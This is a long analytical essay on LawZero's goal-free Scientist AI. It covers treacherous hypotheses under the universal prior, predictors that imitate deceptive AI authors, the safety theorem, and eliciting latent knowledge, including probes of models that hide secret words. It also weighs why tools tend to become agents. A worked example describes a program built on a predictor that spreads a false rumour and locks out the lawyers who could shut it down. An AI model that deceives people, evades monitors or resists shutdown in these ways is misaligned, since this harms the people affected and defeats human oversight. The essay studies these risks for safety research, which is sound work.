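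*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the separate problem that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. A civilisation inside one of the programs therefore could not run it or simulate anyone who did, though it might work with an approximation. A neural network is much more limited and could not simulate a universe in enough detail to contain a civilisation.

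The argument still matters for LawZero, because the Predictor is meant to approximate a posterior whose prior also favours short programs. Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If such a model came to dominate, they say, people would notice it when they asked the Predictor to explain its data. They add that the model would assign a high probability to the harm its agents intend, so the Guardrail would withhold more answers. But this assumes that the model describes its agents' intentions truthfully. In Christiano's story, the hypothesis gives whatever answers suit the civilisation, which could include a low estimate of harm.

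A cautious predictor could offer some protection against treacherous explanations of the behaviour it imitates. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the human for guidance. Suppose one plausible explanation of the human's behaviour gives a 90% chance of opening a valve and a 10% chance of leaving it shut, while another gives 20% and 80%. If the imitator takes the lower figure for each action, it opens the valve with a probability of 20%, leaves it shut with a probability of 10%, and asks the human with a probability of 70%. It asks less often as the differences between the explanations shrink. A treacherous explanation would have to differ from the honest one at the crucial moment, and that difference would make the imitator more likely to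 ask. The protection works only if the honest explanation is among those the imitator considers and a human is there to answer.

### When the accurate answer is a hostile one

A predictor can also produce dangerous text because it predicts well. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that collects text from the internet. When a user starts a document, the model infers what sort of world would contain it and predicts the rest. If the document is a scientific paper dated 2050, that world may include powerful AI systems, and one of them may have written the paper. The model would then predict what such a system would write, including any deception. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a person trying to mimic a malign superintelligence. Nobody should trust that person, even though the person is not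 superintelligent.

Dating the document in the present doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the prompt describes a complete solution to a hard problem. The model estimates a one in a million chance that human researchers would publish such a solution this year, and a one in ten million chance that a hidden, hostile AI would publish it under human names. Given that the document exists, the chance that the AI wrote it is 1 in 11, or about 9%. For a harder problem, the chance that humans would publish a solution might be only one in a billion. If the chance for the AI stayed the same, the probability that it wrote the document would be about 99%. Asking for more impressive work therefore makes a hostile author more likely, even though the predictor's design hasn't changed.

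Hubinger and colleagues tried prompts of this type on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model also trained on human feedback. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote a report that supposedly contained one. The change made the model predict a more confident author, but there is no evidence that the second text was its best attempt at a solution.

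They also tested whether a related model would accept text as coming from the future. It often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fake, including some it accepted with earlier dates, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. They concluded, with some doubt, that models of the time mostly treated such text as written in an unusual present, the case in which the improbable hidden author becomes relevant.

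Their main remedy is to ask only for predictions of what people would do in a world without advanced AI, much as Byrnes proposed asking how a group without an oracle might find a cure. Users can also add details that make a human author more likely, such as that a textbook stayed online for several days, none of them 1 April, and that known experts signed an endorsement. If the training data include dates and web addresses, a user can ask for a page from a particular reliable site. Developers could also remove the facts that make the request implausible from the training data, though the model might then infer that the data had been filtered.

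LawZero's Predictor has a further defence, because it can estimate whether a claim is true as well as what a document will say. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diamond in a vault, an example from an earlier ARC report. If a thief took the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera, a system that predicts only the camera's images would describe the same picture as if the diamond were still there. Users of a language model can likewise specify what the text will show, but not what is true. LawZero's Predictor is meant to let users ask directly whether the diamond is there, or whether a published plan has a hidden flaw. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves this problem, since a network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements.

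### How the safety theorem works

LawZero does not claim that its training could never produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues try to show that this would be very improbable, whichever way the danger arose. Designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is *dangerous* if releasing its answers, with the Guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit compared with withholding every answer. The theorem is:

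Probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell and C_bad both depend on sorting possible Predictors into *loss bands*, groups of Predictors that are about equally far from the Bayesian posterior, as measured by the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks' settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band, at any stage.

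Random networks are almost never accurate, so training makes accurate networks far more common. A comparison across all networks would mix this change with any change in how common dangerous networks are. Comparing only networks in the same band, which are equally accurate, shows whether training favours the dangerous ones.

Suppose there are only three bands and training multiplies the dangerous share in each by at most 10.

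| Distance from the posterior | Dangerous share before training | Largest share after training | Trained Predictors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 10% |
| Medium | 3 in a million | 30 in a million | 30% |
| Small | 2 in a million | 20 in a million | 60% |

The total chance of a dangerous Predictor is the dangerous share in each band times the proportion of trained Predictors in that band, summed over the bands. Here that is at most 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 22 in a million. The theorem's limit is a little looser, at C_bad × R_shell = 10 × 3 = 30 in a million, because it uses the worst share for every band. The general proof uses the same sum. Each band contributes at most C_bad × R_shell times the proportion of Predictors in it, and the proportions add up to 1.

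Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is just algebra once its main premise is granted. That premise requires only that C_bad be finite. If one random network in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by a billion, the theorem would only bound the probability at 1, which is true of any probability. The theorem is reassuring only if C_bad and R_shell are both small enough, and the paper supports this with arguments rather than measurements.

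### Ten thousand errors or one cause

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harmful event is severe psychological damage to many initially healthy users. The damage would build up gradually, so the guardrail would have to approve many harmful replies. Suppose it would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, and 1% of Predictors in a band would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

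This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A Predictor might have learned that it is harmless for people to depend on a chatbot for emotional support, and that one mistaken belief could make it approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors held the belief, the dangerous share would be about 1%. If the approvals required two independent mistakes, each equally common, the share would be 0.01%, and with ten it would be 10⁻²⁰. The result depends on how many separate causes the errors have, and hardly at all on how many errors there are. Bengio and colleagues say that their figures are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, however their errors are related.

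They also argue that errors across many answers would move a Predictor further from the posterior and into a different band. This helps only if training rarely produces Predictors in that band, because R_shell is the largest share in any band, including the inaccurate ones. An appendix avoids this problem by estimating each band separately:

Dangerous share in a band ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − d × Ψ)

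K measures how much training could favour dangerous Predictors by accident, and K₀ measures how much the random starting settings already favour them. N is the number of different patterns of error that would cause the harm. The last term makes the share small. Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, which is enormous, and Ψ reflects how unusual a dangerous pattern of errors is. If the first three terms came to 35 and the last to 100, the limit would be exp(−65), or about 6 × 10⁻²⁹. If the last were only 30, the limit would be exp(5), which rules nothing out because it is more than 1.

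Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the last term can collapse if the dangerous errors lie along directions in which equally accurate networks vary a lot. A shared mistaken belief could be such a direction, because a small difference in the network would change many answers at once.

A learned optimiser would be another shared cause. If the harmful event served its objective, all 10,000 errors would follow from that objective, so the calculation that assumes independent errors leaves out the case that worried Hubinger and colleagues in 2019. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would still have to give answers that differ from the posterior in a coordinated way, and that a Predictor that did this while remaining accurate would be rare. Consequence invariance also means that training gives no signal towards the harm. But training may favour networks that search, because searching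 helps them predict. If networks that search were more often dangerous than equally accurate ones that don't, training would increase the dangerous share without rewarding harm, and C_bad would be larger. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learned optimiser, but it identifies two quantities that any argument about one would have to estimate.

### How to test the premises

Researchers could test the theorem's premises by training many Predictors from independent random starts, sorting them into narrow loss bands and trying to provoke harmful behaviour in each. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell or C_bad is small. To examine C_bad separately, researchers could check whether features that guide training, such as the size of the adjustments it makes, predict which of two equally accurate Predictors is dangerous.

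Finding no dangerous Predictors would prove much less. If none of 1,000 Predictors were dangerous, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), far above one in a million. R_shell is also hard to measure in the accurate bands, because randomly chosen settings almost never give an accurate network. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to sample rare states. They accept that experiments alone can't certify that R_shell is small, and that doing so would also require an argument about how dangerous errors are structured.

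The theorem covers a single Predictor that becomes dangerous through a goal nobody specified. It does not cover errors caused by a lack of data or computing power, misuse by people, agents that developers build on the Predictor, or interactions among several Predictors. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the prior or the training data to produce a harmful result.

Another condition is that the posterior itself would be safe behind the Guardrail. The Guardrail checks each answer separately, so small increases in risk can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1, every one would pass a threshold of 0.5. Together they would raise the log-odds by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000 and turning a one in a million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check this condition for each harmful event and each use of the system, and suggest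 giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers.

The definition of danger also relies on the posterior, because it uses the posterior's estimate of the increase in risk. If the data contained no sign of some hazard, the posterior could give it a very low probability. A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would then count as safe, even if its answers led to the disaster.

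## Whether the design is simpler than choosing good goals

LawZero's safety theorem applies only after someone has decided which harms matter and how much risk to accept. Designers of an agent with good goals would face similar decisions, so leaving goals out may not save much work.

A design can be simpler than another in three ways. Its engineers may have less to specify, they may find it easier to check that they built what they intended, or ordinary training may be more likely to produce it. Designers of a goal-free AI have less to specify than designers of an agent with good goals. It is much less certain that they would find their design easier to check, and training for LawZero's version differs greatly from ordinary training.

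### A map that leaves the choice to the driver

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that shows people results and lets them choose. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky worked for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His main example, reproduced in the post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

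Suppose the fastest route to a station takes 25 minutes and costs 8 dollars in tolls, while a free route takes 35 minutes. A car that chose routes for everybody would need a rule for trading time against money. A map can show both routes without its designers knowing how much anyone's time is worth, and a driver who would pay more than 48 dollars to save an hour will take the toll road.

*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions, in which tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then takes that action, whereas a tool describes it, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. A tool in this sense still searches for the plan that best achieves a goal, so it is not an indifferent predictor.

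Yudkowsky answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He examined a short program that Karnofsky had sketched in a discussion with Jaan Tallinn. It turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the action whose outcome scores highest. Yudkowsky called four parts of it "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without checking every possible plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

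He used Rubik's Cube to show how hard it is to find a plan. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. For harder problems, a practical search returns a good plan that its method can easily produce. The user chooses among the plans the search found, which may not include the best ones.

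Having the program explain its plan brings people's values back into the design. If someone asked Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, nobody could tell from reading it whether the protein it encodes would fold as predicted. So designers would want the program to choose plans and explanations that people can understand, and it would need a rule for choosing them.

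Yudkowsky considered three possible rules for what such a program tells its users. If it aims to give them accurate beliefs, a patient might ask for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program could answer that death is certain and near. The patient might then despair and commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. If the program aims at good outcomes, it might tell the user something false that leads to what it defines as good. If it aims to make the user happy, it might persuade the user to take drugs.

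These examples are a good argument against a system that picks explanations for their effect on the reader. They don't apply directly to LawZero's Predictor, which returns a probability without ranking possible answers by what the reader will do. But somebody still has to decide which questions to ask. A new drug may have 200 predictable effects, and a doctor has time to read about five. The five most probable would be trivial, so choosing the most important ones requires a view of what matters to patients. *Tools versus agents* makes the related point that people can judge a plan only as well as the tool summarises it.

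Bostrom compared the options in more detail in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, lists as one advantage of an oracle that it has less need to understand human intention. People can also apply every method of containment to an oracle, ask it for answers that are hard to find but easy to verify, and compare the answers of several oracles. However, an oracle could give its operator enormous power, and it offers little protection against the operator's foolishness.

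Bostrom was less impressed by the idea of a tool. According to SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* of the book, he worried that a powerful internal search might discover dangerous solutions and that it might develop agent-like behaviour nobody planned. In an online reading group, *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, one participant took him to mean that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. The participant also thought tools seemed safer because they are more transparent, and was fairly sure that no agent would emerge inside a modern constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. That confidence is reasonable for a program whose steps people wrote, but it doesn't carry over to a large neural network.

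### What LawZero's designers still have to specify

The Scientist AI has no goal for its designers to write down, but Bengio and colleagues leave them several other things to supply.

| What designers supply | What it determines | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral prior | How plausible each causal model is before any data | Make a rare disaster look too unlikely |
| Rules for sorting facts from claims | Which records the Predictor treats as observed facts | Turn a common error into a fact |
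| A definition of harm | Which events the Guardrail checks for | Leave some kinds of damage unchecked |
| A threshold for each answer | How much one answer may raise the risk | Release dangerous answers or withhold useful ones |
| A threshold for the whole deployment | How much all the answers together may raise the risk | Approve a system that does gradual damage |

The prior favours causal models with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language used, so the designers have to choose a language too. Plentiful data will usually correct a poor choice, but there is little data on disasters that have never happened. Bengio and colleagues accept that consequence invariance is only as neutral as the prior.

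The definition of harm is the part of the design that most resembles a goal. People have to supply it, and the authors call identifying the right harmful event a "very difficult normative question". They say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They think a rougher definition is enough because it affects only the Guardrail and the safety analysis. The Predictor is not optimised to get answers past the Guardrail.

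If a definition of harm misses 1 in 10,000 harmful plans, an agent that benefits from harm has a reason to look for the exceptions, and it could find about 100 by searching through a million harmful plans. A Predictor that answers without regard to the Guardrail would give an answer the definition misses only about once in every 10,000 harmful answers. The difference shrinks if a person or another program keeps rephrasing a question until a harmful answer gets through.

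The definition has some influence on training, because Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the training questions to bear on the chosen harm. It therefore partly determines what the Predictor practises, but it doesn't change which answers count as correct.

Designers can define harm in ordinary language, and vagueness can make the Guardrail more careful. If they write "serious damage to the river", the Predictor might give 60% to the reading that fish must die and 40% to the reading that lasting pollution is enough. If releasing an answer would bring a 1% chance of dead fish and a 20% chance of lasting pollution, the estimated chance of harm is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.6%. A definition that mentioned only dead fish would give 1%. This works only if the Predictor gives the more worrying reading a reasonable share of the probability.

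The paper describes but does not resolve a trade-off in setting the thresholds. A lower limit for the whole deployment allows less harm, but more Predictors then count as dangerous, which may weaken the theorem's guarantee. For example, if 2 Predictors in a million exceeded a higher limit and 2,000 in a million exceeded a lower one, the guarantee would be a thousand times weaker under the lower limit, assuming that training favoured dangerous Predictors equally in both cases.

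Finally, the Bayesian posterior must itself be safe to act on when the Guardrail is in place. Bengio and colleagues include a simpler result for readers who doubt their claim that training rarely favours dangerous Predictors. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior would be. Safety still depends on both the Predictor becoming accurate and the posterior being safe, and more computing power helps only with the Predictor's accuracy.

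Defining harm for a system built only to understand still requires less detail than choosing good goals for an agent. An agent's goals have to rank outcomes finely, because a capable agent will seek out whatever ranks highest, including outcomes that nobody considered. A definition of harm only has to identify some outcomes to avoid. It can leave trade-offs, such as whether a driver should save time or avoid tolls, to the people who use the system's answers.

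### Whether answers match what the system represents

Checking is harder to compare, because people can't look up the right answers to the questions they most want to ask. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with the vault that holds the diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner picks a sequence whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some pictures look good only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict those pictures correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report such facts.

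A natural approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be confident about what happened, and hope that it would also answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two different reporters. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's understanding into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would conclude.

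In the simple cases, both reporters give the same answers, so training does not favor either one. They differ only when a thief has fooled the camera. The translator then says the diamond is gone, and the simulator says it is still there. Mistakes by the people who label the training cases favor the simulator. If they mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, an accurate translator disagrees with them 100 times, while the simulator copies their mistakes and gets a perfect score.

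Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them, because a capable planner might fool those too. In December 2021 they were optimistic that with a year's work they would get much closer to a solution, or at least learn why one was so hard to find.

Bengio and colleagues claim that their design solves part of the problem, because a user can ask the Predictor directly whether the diamond is there. They add that the Explainer has to state the hidden facts behind an estimate, so the training objective can penalise an answer that doesn't fit those facts.

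Suppose the Predictor gives a 40% chance that a screen is blocking the camera, and a 5% chance that the diamond is there if the camera is blocked and 99% if it isn't. The overall chance that the diamond is there must be 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.99, or about 61%. If the Predictor answers 95%, the objective can penalise the inconsistency without anyone opening the vault. But if the Predictor also wrongly put the chance of a screen at 1%, an overall answer of 98% would be consistent. Only other evidence, such as a record of someone buying the screen, could then expose the error. To keep the 1% estimate, the Predictor would have to find another explanation for every such record, and the objective is meant to penalise that.

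The authors concede that the problem is "not fully resolved". A learned optimiser, for example, might produce coherent explanations while shifting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that the guarantee does not depend on solving the whole problem, because an optimiser that did not show up in the explanations would need the coordinated errors that the safety theorem covers. They acknowledge that the Predictor could meet their standard of caution even if its hidden layers encoded conclusions that never appeared in its answers.

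### Why perfect feedback is not enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the concern about human simulators as a theorem. They distinguish truthfulness (giving the correct answer) from honesty (giving the answer one believes is most likely). A football referee who accepts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, so rewarding correct answers seems a good way to teach honesty.

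This works only for questions that resemble those in training. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation. A training method that has no preference among systems that perform perfectly in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, because every sufficiently capable system will then copy the evaluator.

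The theorem rules out only certainty that a system is honest, so honest systems may still be likely in practice. It also assumes that developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables, which leaves out some of the problem's hardest cases. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both this paper and LawZero's.

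LawZero may have an answer, since its training signal is not an evaluator's verdict. If the posterior were the only best solution to its objective, training would favor honest answers over simulated ones even on questions that nobody can check. Bengio and colleagues state this uniqueness as a requirement but have not published an objective that meets it. The ambiguity could also return if the Predictor learned to treat "x is true" as "a well-informed person would believe x".

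### Looking inside the network

Researchers have made progress by looking beyond a system's answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simple measurements of a network's internal activity recovered correct answers even when its outputs were wrong. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first one leaves out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also treats the gap between what a model knows and what it answers as an observed fact. It trains a model under several levels of oversight, then uses what the model has learned about an ideal evaluator. People can't supply that level of oversight, so this step requires a similar generalization from easy cases to hard ones.

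A more general method uses one language model to answer questions about the internal activity of another. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to do this on varied tasks matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of uncovering hidden information. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that had learned to use a secret word without revealing it. It found that training an oracle further on these models' activity could give it a blind spot for the concept it was supposed to find.

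The reader's confidence can mislead too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested several measures of confidence on models with secret words. For one 27-billion-parameter model, one measure was on average higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Calculating confidence from the probabilities the reader gave to five fixed labels made it informative again. An auditor who wanted to know whether a Predictor was hiding something would therefore also need to check the reader on cases where the truth was already known.

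*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging about simply asking a model what it believes. The researchers inferred a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then measured how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability recovered. It recovered over 90% for the best models and much less for weaker ones. But the inferred belief is an estimate from the model's own outputs, so a system that consistently spoke and acted on what a person would believe might also score well. The test therefore can't distinguish such a system from one that reports its own beliefs.

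None of these methods can show that a network has no goals. A goal-free predictor is easier to check in ordinary ways, because people can compare its forecasts with events and its explanations with the evidence, but they have no set of correct answers for judging whether a goal is good. Still, good forecasts don't show that the network lacks a goal, and developers would want the same methods to inspect an agent's motives.

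### Whether ordinary training would produce one

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes Karnofsky's view that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI means AI with broad, human-like abilities. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without asking permission. For example, computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought software consults people when their advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and that it usually isn't.

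Language models have given both views some support. Training on text alone produced base models with wide knowledge and no built-in task beyond continuing a document, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. Developers then trained the models further with rewards and connected them to tools, and they now sell many of them as agents. Gwern Branwen anticipated this change in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that AI limited to computing for people would be less intelligent and efficient than AI that also acts.

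Even a base model doesn't fit LawZero's design, because it has learned from raw human text. LawZero's rules for the training data, the starting network, rewards and the choice between versions each forbid something developers now do because it is convenient or profitable.

Ordinary training would not produce an agent with reliably good goals either, since a system can learn the wrong goal and still get a perfect training score. But developers can improve an agent's behaviour gradually, starting from the models they already have. To get LawZero's full guarantee, a developer would have to set those models aside and pay for a new one before knowing whether it would be as capable.

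## What happens when people and software act on its answers

LawZero's kind of training might work as intended and produce a Predictor that favours no outcome over another. The people who used its answers would still have goals, and so might their software. The safety theorem from Bengio and colleagues covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, so it does not rule out someone making the Predictor part of an agent.

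### An agent in a few lines of code

A construction company wants a town to vote for a new bridge. It writes a short program that uses a goal-free predictor to estimate how likely the vote is to pass after each of three actions. The predictor gives 45% if the company holds a public meeting, 40% if it publishes its costs, and 62% if it spreads a false rumour about the bridge's main opponent. The program carries out the action with the highest estimate, so it spreads the rumour.

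All three forecasts may be accurate, and the predictor has no stake in the bridge. But the program and the predictor together choose an action for its effect on the world, which makes the pair an agent. The goal is in one line of code, which in effect gives a "yes" vote a utility of 1 and gives no weight to anything else, including the opponent's reputation.

Instrumental subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown, return when a program uses the predictor's answers to pursue a goal. Suppose the predicted 62% chance that the vote passes assumes that the program keeps running. There is a 20% chance that the company's lawyers will switch it off first, which would cut the vote's chance to 30%. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 30%, or 55.6%. If the program could lock the lawyers out, an accurate predictor would put the chance back at 62%, so the program would lock them out. This happens even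 if the predictor has no self-model and would lose nothing by being switched off.

Bengio sees the same construction as an opportunity. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an honest predictor can answer questions about actions, such as how likely one is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. A program that acts on the answers then has a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. If the company's safety goal ruled out lying about people, the predictor might give the rumour a 1% chance of achieving both goals and the public meeting a 44% chance, so the program would hold the meeting. The result depends on how well people word the safety goal and how well the predictor estimates the chance of achieving it.

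Better predictors also make it easier for other people to build agents. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* suggests that language models that can plan well but don't take actions speed up progress on later agents. The post considers whether researchers should therefore speed up work on agents and slow down work on planners, so that the first influential agents arrive while planning is still poor. This makes sense only if people are going to build agents anyway.

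### A search that finds the predictor's mistakes

An agent usually has more than three options. Imagine a program that generates 1,000 plans for curing a disease, each with a 2% chance of working. The predictor correctly gives 2% to 99 plans in every 100, but gives the other one 90%. A person who asked about one plan at random would get a good estimate 99% of the time, but a search for the best plan would find about ten overrated ones and pick one of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that no plan is overrated is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

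The search selects overrated plans because it ranks plans by the predictor's estimates, including the mistaken ones, even though the predictor has no preference for those plans. Adding some good plans may not prevent this. If the list also included five plans whose 90% ratings were accurate, the top group would have about fifteen plans, and the program would still pick a bad one two times out of three.

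Bengio and colleagues argue that as computing power grows, the probability of meeting a question on which the Predictor is confident and the Bayesian posterior is not should shrink towards zero. This would help, but the number of overrated plans a search finds depends on its size as well as on the error rate. If the Predictor overrated one plan in a million, a search through 1,000 plans would have about a 0.1% chance of finding an overrated one, while a search through a billion would find about 1,000. The posterior can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect approximation to it would overrate some plans.

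One remedy is to use the Predictor's uncertainty. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, the system would give something like a confidence interval with each probability. If the range was 5% to 95% for an overrated plan and 70% to 80% for a sound one, a program that ranked plans by the low end of their ranges would choose the sound plan. This works only if the ranges are wide where the estimates are wrong, and a predictor can give a narrow range around a wrong estimate.

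A second predictor would also help. If each predictor independently overrated 1 plan in 100, both would overrate about 1 in 10,000, and a search through 1,000 plans would have roughly a 10% chance of finding one that both overrated. But predictors trained on the same records would probably share many of their mistakes.

### True answers that do harm

A correct answer can still cause harm. As Byrnes recognised in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a description of a cure for cancer might omit that the treatment would start a plague, because the question was only about cancer. He proposed asking follow-up questions, but somebody has to think of the right ones. A predictor might correctly give a 97% chance that a drug will remove a tumour and a 2% chance that the patient will be alive a year later. A doctor who asked only about the tumour would not learn that the patient would probably die. LawZero's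 Guardrail improves on this by estimating harm whatever the user asks, but it covers only the kinds of harm its designers defined.

An accurate answer might also recommend building an agent. The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that if someone asked the system how to cure cancer, the steps it gave could include creating an agent to do it. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect this. A good plan uses the resources of whoever asked for it, and the AI is one of the most powerful of these, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

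Such a plan does nothing until somebody carries it out, and the questioner could ask for plans that involve no AI. Byrnes even counted on people asking about agents, because he hoped a safe oracle would help them design a safe agent. The answer could be useful or dangerous, depending on how carefully people check the design.

Two readers of Wiblin's interview assumed that a Scientist AI would answer honestly, but disagreed about how careful people would be. One hoped that researchers would ask a slightly superhuman Scientist AI whether their plan for controlling a stronger system would end in disaster, and would stop if it put the chance at 88.5%. The other expected only a few people to do this. Many would ask it how to build a superintelligence, and others would go ahead despite the 88.5% estimate, to build one before reckless people did.

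Some people will want to cause harm, and a guarantee about the Predictor's own goals cannot stop them. Bengio told Wiblin he now thinks a small group using AI to set up a lasting dictatorship is probably more likely than people accidentally losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent that loss of control. He proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another.

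The code around the Predictor is open to inspection, but people who can read it can also delete it. Bengio's 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, made this point about models that anyone can download, whose users can remove the lines that contain safety conditions. Without the Guardrail, the Predictor would estimate the yield of a recipe for poison as readily as the right dose of a medicine. The design therefore also depends on keeping the trained network away from people who would misuse it, a problem it shares with other powerful AI systems.

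### When people stop checking

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will check an advisory system's answers less as they come to trust it, so they may have less control than they seem to. Checking can even become harmful as the advice improves. A reviewer who reverses half of the bad recommendations and, by mistake, 2% of the good ones will reverse more good recommendations than bad ones once fewer than about 4% are bad.

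| Bad recommendations per 1,000 | Errors the reviewer prevents | Errors the reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | about 20 |

With the better adviser, the reviewer makes things worse on average, and his employer has a good reason to remove him. Removing him could still be a mistake if one of the five errors he would have prevented was catastrophic, because the table counts every error equally.

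Branwen's essay describes how people's role shrank in "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The essay also cites signs that work pressure was turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps.

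### Why agents tend to win

Branwen's economic argument starts with speed. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can't make the firm more than twice as fast. A rival that removes the person doesn't have this limit. Customers also tend to want results more than advice. Someone using a map wants to arrive, and would often be happy to let the car drive.

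One reader of Wiblin's interview imagined two armies, one with a superintelligent system that tells soldiers where to aim and the other with a superintelligent system that fires the gun. The reader thought the second army would have an obvious advantage, even if the first army's system understood the battlefield slightly better. The reader expected similar contests in business.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that the leading laboratories are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. In November 2026, HeadTopics' *AI Agents Build Biotech Labs as Start-Ups Shrink to Single Operators* reported that two entrepreneurs based in Helsinki built two automated biology laboratories themselves and handed the third to an AI agent. The agent manages a budget of about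 $500,000, buys the instruments and tells human contractors how to install them. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and the entrepreneurs have a business to promote, so the story is weak evidence of how well the agent works. It does show that some customers now want software to make the decisions and people to carry out its instructions.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever acting helps. Choosing which data to collect is one action that can help. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would. But the argument assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting does not help. It also compares only performance, so an agent that was slightly better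 at its job would count as superior even if it occasionally seized a data centre.

The economic argument for agents is strongest where decisions are fast and frequent. In a 1,000-day drug trial, a person who spends a day checking the plan adds 0.1% to the time, so removing that person saves almost no time. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may also slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

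### Learning without experiments

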